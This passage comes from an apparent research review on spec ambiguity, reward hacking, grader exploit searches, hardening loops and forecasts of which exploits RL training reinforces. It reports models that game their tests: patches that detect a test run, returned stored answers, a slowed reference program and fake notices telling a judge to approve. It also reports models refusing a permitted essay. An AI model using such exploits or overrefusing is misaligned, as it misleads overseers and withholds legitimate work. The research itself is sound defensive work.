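One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to "not promote or condone" made judgments more consistent, cutting average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027, but it did so partly by removing the duty to oppose these practices. A cake recipe, for example, plainly satisfies the new rule, while it is debatable whether it satisfies the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning. He and colleagues accept, however, that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's makers intended.

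Designers may also leave a rule open on purpose. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, says that rigid rules can lead to poor outcomes and that judgment adapts better to new situations. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and recording the positions the drafters did not adopt. A watchdog could then treat disagreement over a settled provision as a likely fault and disagreement over other provisions as expected. So far the proposal has been tested only in simulations of the drafting process, without training any models.

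### Other reasons to disagree, and to agree

Models can disagree about a rule that is clear. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers under 21 principles, one at a time. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where they did not conflict and at least one favoured an answer, human annotators still chose the other answer 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 percent in another. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes these cases as misreading or ignoring the text, which redrafting might not fix. Some may instead be errors by GPT-4o, because the study used its verdicts to decide what each principle required.

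Two OpenAI models may also differ because they learned from different versions of the Model Spec, or because one learned the rules less well. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues point out that the public does not know which version OpenAI used to train a given model.

Forced-choice questions can also create an apparent priority where a model has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models took one of these options in 48 to 100 percent of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had models write free answers, which makes the problem less severe, but the scenarios were built to force a trade-off.

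Some differences in test results are noise. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) tests models on dilemmas such as whether to help a user with few savings write an impulsive resignation letter. It counts a choice only if the model makes the same one when the options are reversed. Even then, a model's priorities varied noticeably between versions of the test, and the researchers had to average over 21 versions to measure differences between models reliably.

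Data from He et al. allow a rough check on whether disagreement between models tracks ambiguity in the text. He et al. gave five judge models 56 rules adapted from Claude's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios. They also ranked the rules by how much a single judge's verdicts varied across the 12 readings, since differences in training cannot cause that variation. The five rules that most divided the models do not overlap with the five that varied most across readings. The first list includes showing "caution and conservative judgment", and the second includes respecting privacy and property.

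Two unrelated lists of five rules out of 56 would have no rule in common about 61 percent of the time, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence. Still, it gives no sign that the two measures find the same faulty rules. Telling all five judges to use the same reading of a rule usually reduced their disagreement, which suggests that some of it arose because they tend to interpret rules differently. For the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, only a few of the 12 readings reduced disagreement.

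Models can also agree with one another when something is wrong. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this breaches the Model Spec, which calls for the assistant to present views from any point on the opinion spectrum and includes an example of helping a tobacco company with a business plan. A search for disagreement would miss this case, whether the fault lies in the document or in the models' training. Berlin and Swanda use models from different vendors because models from one family tend to share biases, but models from different vendors can also make the same errors.

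### Reading the document directly

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues avoid inferring faults from behaviour. Their tool, VeriSpec, splits the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition for when it applies and a requirement for what the assistant must then do. It groups related rules and has Claude Opus 5 look for pairs that clash. Two rules $i$ and $j$ of equal authority are inconsistent if

$$\exists s:\; P_i(s) \land P_j(s) \land \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s), Q_j(s)\big)$$

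In words, some situation $s$ meets both conditions ($P$), but no response can meet both requirements ($Q$), even after the model considers exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. The tool ignores clashes between rules of different authority because the Model Spec already ranks them. For every report, Opus 5 has to describe the situation, explain why no response meets both requirements, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the clash.

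| Method, five attempts each | Reports | Confirmed by two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 |
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 |
| Grouped rules, no proof required | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 |

Pasting the document into a prompt produced only false alarms, often because the model missed a nearby exception. Requiring a proof, as VeriSpec does, removed most of these, but eight of its 13 reports were still wrong. Nobody knows how many contradictions VeriSpec missed, and it does not look for gaps or loose wording. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five confirmed contradictions and began discussing them internally.

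### A control that changes only the text

To distinguish the effects of a faulty rule from those of differences in the models' training, researchers would have to change the text and keep the models the same. They could take a clause that careful readers agree is clear and make a second version with a known fault, for instance by deleting an exception or adding a conflicting rule. The same models would then judge the same scenarios several times with each version in the prompt. A third version, reworded without a change in meaning, would show how much rewording alone shifts the verdicts.

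As an invented example, suppose the models split on 20 of 100 scenarios under the clear version, 22 under the harmless rewording and 50 under the faulty version. Training and chance would then explain about 20 of the 50 splits under the faulty version, and the fault would explain about 30. If the models agreed in a scenario where the planted conflict leaves no acceptable answer, the test would have missed the fault, possibly because the models share a bias. VeriSpec's five confirmed contradictions could serve as natural test cases, with repaired versions as the clear ones.

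Berlin and Swanda do something close to this when they relabel the same conversations after each edit, but they don't include the harmless rewording or the planted faults. Even the full experiment would only test how models read a document in their prompt. Zhang and colleagues' inference is about models that learned a document in training. Testing it would require training copies of one model on the clear and faulty versions, with several copies for each version to measure chance variation.

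## Searching for exploits by attacking the grader

When a grader is code, anyone who suspects a flaw can submit a wrong answer and see whether it passes. An *exploit search* does this systematically, with a language model as the attacker. The attacker proposes answers meant to pass without doing the task, and the real grader scores them. The people running the search then check whether the accepted answers are wrong.

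That check usually relies on a *reference solution*, an answer known to be right. Coding tasks often come with one. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports in open-source Python projects. Each task contains the report (the "issue"), the code before the fix, a set of tests, and the project developers' fix (the "gold patch"). A model reads the issue, submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), and succeeds if the tests pass. AI developers train models on similar tasks, with the test result as the reward.

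Let $V(y)=1$ mean that the tests accept patch $y$, let $y^*$ be the reference solution, and let $Z$ be a set of inputs to try. A task is *hackable* if

$$\exists y:\; V(y)=1 \;\land\; \exists z \in Z:\; y(z) \neq y^*(z)$$

In words, some patch passes the tests but gives a different result from the reference on at least one input. A search can try only the patches the attacker thinks of and the inputs in $Z$, so it can find flaws in a grader but cannot prove that the grader has none.

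### An audit of 49 coding tasks

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied this definition to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix it must not write. Of the 127 patches Rajan ran, 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

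Rajan then compared these patches with the reference in two stages. The first removed any patch whose changed lines matched the reference apart from trivial differences such as spacing. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. On three of the 14 tasks, every patch that passed was the correct fix, which left 11 hackable tasks (22.4 percent). Without the comparison, the figure would have been 28.6 percent. Some of the real exploits applied the repair only when they detected that a test was running, and others returned the exact value a test expected.

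Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the reference excerpt and three times without it.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks out of 49 | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 28, 29 and 28 (57.8% on average) | 12, 11 and 9 (21.8%) |
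| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 14, 18 and 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7 and 3 (10.2%) |

Every row used the same tests, so a hackability rate means little without the name of the attacker. The three runs in the second row found almost the same number of hackable tasks, but the sets differed. Together they found 35 tasks, and each run missed at least six of them.

The right-hand column is stricter because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a reasonable fix. If the two behave differently only on an unusual input that the issue never mentions, it may be unclear which is wrong. When Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and counted only those that looked like genuine hacks, the rate was 16.3 percent.

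Comparing patches with the reference mattered most when the attacker had not seen the reference. In those three runs, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31 percent) were the correct fix, although the attacker had offered them as exploits and had named one of them "minimal true fix". When the attacker could see the excerpt, only 6 of 141 passing patches were the correct fix. Many of the fixes are short, so the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. The attacker may also remember some of the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given a snippet of the description, reproduced the exact reference patch for one of the Django tasks in Rajan's sample.

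A policy in training would not see the reference, so the third row is closer to its situation than the second. But the attacker in that row still saw the tests, which models evaluated on SWE-bench do not see. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the percentages may not hold for the other ten.

### Why leaderboard scores could not validate the audit

If hackable tasks have loose tests, models should pass them more often than other tasks. Rajan tested this on 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. The submissions passed the 28 tasks from Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. The gap was in that direction for 130 of the 134 submissions. Random sets of tasks matched for difficulty showed a gap this large in at most one of 2,000 draws.

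But the same pattern would appear if the hackable tasks were simply easier to pass. Sonnet 5.5 got at least one patch through on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones, and flagging those 32 gave nearly the same gap (27.1 points). When Rajan also matched the random sets on whether the attacker could pass the task at all, the hackable tasks no longer stood out clearly (p = 0.09). Tasks that were hackable in at least two of the three runs did stand out (p = 0.014), so loose tests probably raise scores somewhat. However, this comparison is limited because 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in any run were hackable, which left only four that were not.

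The first version of the audit, which lacked the comparison with the reference, reported a gap of 14.1 points. Random flags produced a gap of that size 8 percent of the time. The gap appeared in 123 of the 134 submissions, but this agreement added little evidence because they had all attempted the same 49 tasks. Three of the 14 flagged tasks were false alarms, and removing them cut the gap to 7.6 points.

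### Wrong answers that tests had already rewarded

Attacking a grader shows what it would accept from a model trying to cheat, but Rajan also checked what graders had accepted from models just doing their tasks. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference, and 169 (19.4 percent) gave a different result on a case that the issue describes.

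Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 of them to be wrong fixes, or 6.9 percent of the 873. It considered most of the others harmless, for instance because they returned the same items in a different order. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4 percent counting only the fixes both models called wrong, and 10.5 percent counting those that either did, but no person labelled any of the cases. One wrong fix recognised the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. In Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from Nvidia, 9 of 384 rewarded attempts (2.3 percent) were wrong fixes.

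On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks (8 percent) with one or two attempts at each. The reviewing models confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9 percent) from five of the highest-scoring models. Both figures are lower bounds, but they suggest that models working normally use only some of the exploits that an attacker can find.

Attackers can also miss flaws in a grader. In Terminal-Bench-Science, where tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters, an attacking agent failed to cheat on any of 61 tasks. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs with fixed rules rather than a language model, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five of the 40 graders he tested this way accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The agent had been looking for shortcuts, whereas these graders had tolerances that were too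 loose or ignored part of the output.

### Running the repairs

Once an attacker has found an exploit, a model can write a new test to block it, which should fail on the exploit and pass on the reference solution. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 of the SWE-bench tasks and ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the correct fix. Those he examined had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion of the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

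Some developers use a model judge to decide whether a new test blocks an exploit. Rajan's judge gave 92 positive verdicts, and running the tests could settle 61 of them. The judge was right in 31 of those cases. In 14 others, the test rejected the reference solution as well as the exploit, and in the remaining 16 it accepted both. In runs that first discarded every test the reference solution failed, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases. In the run without this filter, the judge's verdicts counted seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

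Model judges have also done badly at grading other kinds of work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 450 hand-labelled runs in which an agent operated simulated phone apps. Only about half of the runs the judge passed deserved to pass (a precision of 0.53). A verifier that compared the agent's actions with reference actions had a precision of 0.99.

Models can write good repairs if someone runs the tests. Rajan later searched more of the SWE-agent-LM data, bringing the number of wrong fixes to 324. For 290 of them, he obtained a test that passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch. But the reference is only one correct answer, and a test that passes on it might still fail on others.

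### Attacker and repairer in a loop

A grader can have several flaws, so repairing one is often not enough. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to cheat on 1,968 computer-terminal tasks. The models saw the task description but not the grader's code. On a task that required setting up a virtual display with three resolutions, the attackers got past the tests in three separate ways: installing fake packages, running a fake process, and substituting a program that printed the right resolutions.

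A model judge separated cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked 49 of the flagged tasks by hand. They counted 323 hackable tasks (16 percent). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22 percent) for an audit with the same number of successful cheats. Both counts include 238 hackable tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, so the difference comes from the other collections, where the count doubled from 85 to 171.

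Zhong and colleagues repair such tasks by running three models in a loop. A *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task, and a *fixer* changes the grader to reject the exploit. A *solver* then attempts the task as intended, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The loop repeats for up to ten rounds, with the hacker attacking the repaired grader each time.

The hacker was given the grader's code so that a weak model could find flaws that a stronger one might otherwise find first. In KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, the score compares a submission's running time with that of a reference program. On two occasions, hackers that had read the code raised their scores by slowing down the reference program. In 49 attempts on the same task without the code, no hacker found this exploit.

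On KernelBench, the loop cut cheating by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 76 percent of attempts to zero, but the resulting grader also rejected every honest solution. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference solution in place of a solver. The reference never calls a standard function that appears in the task instructions' example, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax two of its defences. Cheating stayed at zero, and 98 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed, the same share as before hardening.

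On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where a model did act as solver, cheating fell from 39 to 17 percent, but honest passes also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In one task, the fixer added a check that compared the solver's gradients with a reference. This stopped cheats but also rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the objective. The figures count every honest attempt that passed, so some of the other lost passes may have been wrong answers that the old tests had accepted.

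Zeng and colleagues kept more of the honest solutions passing. Their graders run in a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the task is supposed to produce, so the agent cannot tamper with the grader directly. Before accepting a repair, they rerun saved honest solutions, have a model review the repair, and have a solver attempt the task from scratch. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives the results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, as a share of its attempts.

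| What Opus 5 attempted | Original grader | Separate sandbox only | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs caused few honest attempts to fail here, apparently because of the checks on each repair. Without those checks, only 71.2 percent of honest attempts passed at the end. One repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed a new, correct one because it no longer copied a file that the solution needed. Honest passes fell more on 155 SETA tasks, from 95.3 to 90.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 92.5 to 84.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

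In the row for cheating after reading the code, Opus 5 still cheated on 71.6 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. This suggests that many flaws remain and have mainly become harder to find. A policy in training usually cannot read the grader, but it may make thousands of attempts. The results cover only tasks that the weak model could solve, because the loop needs a working solver.

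This method cannot repair some graders. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the sealed environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test run there can detect whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### A training run that labels its own exploits

The attackers described so far follow a prompt and have not been trained against the grader. Developers can also search for exploits by training a model with reinforcement learning in a trial run. The prompt tells the model to look for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and write a fixed label and a short explanation each time. As exploits become more common during training, the developers can find them by searching the transcripts for the label. They check each one, fix the environment, and continue until no new exploits appear. Then they start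 the real run with an ordinary prompt.

The attacker in the trial run can be the same model the developers intend to train, and it is trained on the same reward, so its exploits should resemble those the model would learn in the real run. The developers should not deploy the trial model, because it has been trained to find exploits, and Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments suggests that it could pick up other harmful behaviour along with the cheating.

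The method's weak point is that it relies on the model to label its own exploits, while the grader rewards an exploit whether or not the model reports it. The developers may therefore have to reward honest reports, for instance with a bonus for each reported exploit they confirm and a small penalty for each false report. The model also has to recognize an exploit before it can label it. It can report a plan to edit a test file, but it may never label flattery that it produces out of habit. Reported exploits are also harder to confirm when the scores come from human raters. So far, the evidence that this method works is informal and comes from a single environment.

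### Graders that reject correct work

A grader can also reject correct answers. This is another form of misspecification, because a correct answer then scores no better than a wrong one, and it can encourage cheating. Anthropic found that environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour if models can cheat in them or can succeed only by cheating.

OpenAI looked for this error in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix does not need. One test imports a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description leaves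 out. One description covers a single bug, but the project's developers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

A strong model kept failing these tasks, so the rate of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, about 16 percent of the 500 tasks are faulty even if all the others are sound. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

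It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, agents that could run the tests investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent). The two groups differed most over tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 percent of the tasks, but the agents' for only 4.1 percent. These are the tests that let exploits through, so having an agent inspect the tests does not replace attacking them.

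To demonstrate a wrongful rejection, an auditor needs a correct answer that fails the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had to support every suspected wrongful rejection with an alternative fix that the tests actually rejected. The audit concluded that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks reject correct patches, and the two models agreed on 963 of them. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but someone still has to judge whether that fix is correct. Comparing it with the reference fix is not enough, since a valid alternative may behave differently. Most attempted repairs added the missing requirement to the task description, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit.

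Checking whether a grader rejects correct work can easily miss cases where it accepts wrong work. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the engineers who first screened SWE-bench Verified measured only whether its tests rejected valid patches, and it recommends publishing both error rates or neither. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro left many exploits in place. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), its maintainers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They accepted a rewritten description only if a new solution, written from that description alone, passed the hidden tests. This check makes correct work likely to pass but does little to ensure that wrong work fails. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploits in 23.

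Searchers can also test whether model judges accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Veritas* (2026) examines MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which one model judge grades every task. On 72 of the 500 tasks, the judge gave different verdicts when given the same answer again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that had only been reworded. $\tau^2$-bench mostly grades by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. On 33 of its 146 tasks, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted one that did the task slightly wrong.

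### When loopholes appear faster than repairs

Finding exploits costs little. Rajan spent $14.36 on model use for the three runs with Sonnet 5.5 and the comparisons on SWE-bench. Repairs take more work, and he reports that engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

Anthropic ran into this problem in its own training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each environment the systems flagged. The company wrote that reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them", which was one reason for its freeze in April. In its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

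Loops like that of Zeng and colleagues could reduce the work of writing repairs, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a correct solution when the models disagree. If a developer has confirmed more exploits than there is time to repair, the best ones to start with depend on which exploits the policy is likely to learn.

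## Forecasting which exploit training will reinforce

A developer with more confirmed exploits than time to repair them needs to know which ones the policy will find during training and when, if ever, each will dominate its behaviour. Attacking the grader shows only whether an exploit exists, because the grader passes or fails a wrong answer regardless of which policy wrote it. Discovery and dominance also depend on what the policy tends to write and how the developer trains it.

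*Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) starts from a case where a list of flaws would have given the wrong forecast of what training would exploit. Huang and colleagues had used small language models to judge maths answers. One judge accepted nonsense answers at a high rate in tests before training, but the policy trained against it did not exploit this flaw. A policy did exploit a second, more accurate judge that they had fine-tuned from the first.

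### Counting rewarded exploits

Lyu and colleagues train their policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. At each step, the policy writes several answers to every problem in a batch. An exploit can earn a reward only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it.

Let $p$ be the exploit's *propensity*, the share of the policy's answers that use it before training. Let $f$ be the judge's *false-acceptance rate* for it, the share of problems on which the judge accepts that wrong answer. If the judge is about as lenient on the problems where the policy uses the exploit as on the rest, any one answer has a probability of $pf$ of being a rewarded exploit. This product is the *exposure*. With $N$ answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

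$$E = N \times p \times f$$

Lyu and colleagues used 32 problems with eight answers each, so $N$ is 256, and they give exposure in rewarded answers per step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy produces 256 answers a step. In 2 percent of them it opens with a stock phrase instead of an answer, and the judge accepts this 60 percent of the time. That gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded answers a step. A second exploit appears in 0.5 percent of answers and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, which gives about 1.2 rewarded answers a step. The judge accepts the second exploit more often when it appears, but the first is rewarded more than twice as often overall. If an exploit needed 300 rewards to take hold, and the rates stayed constant, the first would reach that total at about step 98 and the second at about step 260.

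### Thirty-six training runs

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. A separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were actually correct. The researchers looked for 14 known patterns, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a fake system notice telling the judge to approve the answer.

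The untouched policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which would earn less than 0.03 rewards per step even from a judge that accepted them all. To make the patterns more common, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the set, and appeared once at each percentage across three versions of the policy. This changed the policy's propensity to produce each pattern but not the judges' weaknesses, so the experiment tests whether propensity has an effect of its own.

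Before training, the researchers measured each propensity from 4,000 sampled answers and each false-acceptance rate on 471 problems. The 36 main runs, including three controls with no planted patterns, used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive regular tests.

This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-acceptance rate came first in six runs, and the one with the highest propensity came first in two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited ranked highest on neither measure. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. That threshold came from runs with four of the judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in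 eight of nine runs with the other three judges.

False-acceptance rates were still informative. In random pairs of one pattern that took hold and one that did not, exposure ranks the former higher 97 percent of the time, and the false-acceptance rate does so 94 percent of the time. A list sorted by false-acceptance rate would therefore have had most of the dangerous patterns near the top. Exposure's main advantage was picking which of them came first.

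The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six later runs are more convincing because each had its own starting policy. The researchers planted only two patterns in each policy, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six runs. The table gives one run for each pair of patterns.

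| Judge and planted pattern | Propensity | False-acceptance rate | Rewarded answers per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: "my advanced algorithms" show the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| Same run: "Correct", with a promise of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| Qwen2.5-7B: "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Exploited first, at step 40 |
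| Same run: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Exploited from step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: "Correct", with a promise of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| Same run: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

The forecasts of timing were much less precise. For the first run in the table, the central estimate was step 82, with a 90 percent range from 44 to 153. All six exploits took hold within their ranges but earlier than their central estimates. A developer can use a range that covers a third of the training run to decide when to start watching closely, but not to predict how long training will stay free of exploits.

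Four further runs simulated a repair by using a fixed rule to reject one pattern. Two blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had before. The other two blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. Repairing flaws in order of false-acceptance rate can therefore waste effort, and repairing only the exploit with the highest exposure may gain little time.

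### Hard problems and second exploits

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, a pattern took hold on the hard problems and none did on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take hold on easy problems.

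The likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an *advantage*, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An answer's advantage is about 2.5 when it is the only one in its group to pass, and about 0.5 when six pass. Training therefore reinforces an exploit more strongly on hard problems, where it is often the only accepted answer, than on easy ones, where several honest solutions also pass. In these runs, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy sets also drew on different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

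The formula also explains the one wrong prediction among the four blocked-pattern runs. Exposure had predicted that training would reinforce the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30 percent of the time. But the judge accepted 26 percent of all the starting policy's answers, so the notice did only slightly better than average and training reinforced it little. Lyu and colleagues propose an adjusted score that subtracts this average from the false-acceptance rate. The adjusted score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than plain exposure, but they report it as a secondary analysis.

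Exposure predicts little about what happens after the first exploit takes hold. In four two-pattern runs, the pattern with the higher false-acceptance rate started with the lower exposure. In three of them, that pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end, despite a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. Early in training, an exploit competes with ordinary answers, many of which are wrong. Once the first exploit makes up most of each group, the group average rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In the invented example, the exploit with 90 percent acceptance could overtake the one with 60 percent later if the policy still writes it occasionally. Developers planning a long run therefore have reason to repair the flaws with the highest false-acceptance rates too, even those with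 low exposure.

All this evidence comes from one small policy, 14 patterns the researchers already knew, and habits they planted. Some newer judges also resist these patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each one on at most 1.5 percent of problems, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 85 percent. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples probably has an exposure below 0.2, which would make it harmless in a 300-step run like these. This gives little assurance about a much longer run, or about a larger model that may learn exploits outside the list.

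### Simulating when cheating takes over

*SimHack* addresses the third question, when an exploit will dominate. It defines the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers are hacks. It forecasts onset for a particular *recipe*, which consists of a starting policy, an ordered set of problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

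The simulator does not model the neural network. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities: that the policy's answer is correct, that it is a hack, or that it is something else. The researchers estimate the starting values by sampling the untrained policy. Each simulated step then has three parts. The simulator selects the problems that the recipe schedules, draws the types of answer at random from their current probabilities, and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

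$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of answers just drawn, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to records of real training runs on a smaller model.

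Because the draws are random, repeated simulations give a range of onsets. If the policy hacks a problem in 1 percent of its answers, 16 answers have a 15 percent chance of including at least one hack for training to reinforce, and 64 answers have a 47 percent chance. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore diverge early by luck. The real runs also tended to reach onset sooner when the policy wrote more answers per problem.

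For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using one recipe. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model and ran each recipe ten times to check the forecasts. As a comparison, they used five of the real runs to predict the median onset of the other five.

| Recipe for the larger model | Simulator's error | Error using five real runs |
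|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator had ordered all eight recipes correctly. The zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never reached half of the answers, since the researchers recorded the last step as the onset for such runs. Without that row, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent. Its advantage was smaller in predicting early onsets, the steps by which a fifth of runs would have turned to hacking.

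The forecasts were good enough to help choose the order of training problems. The researchers designed several orders by hand and picked four that did well in simulation. In real training, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four simpler orders, such as random or easiest first. Hacking began earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems, where honest answers seldom compete with hacks, are left until late in the run. This fits Lyu and colleagues' result on hard problems.

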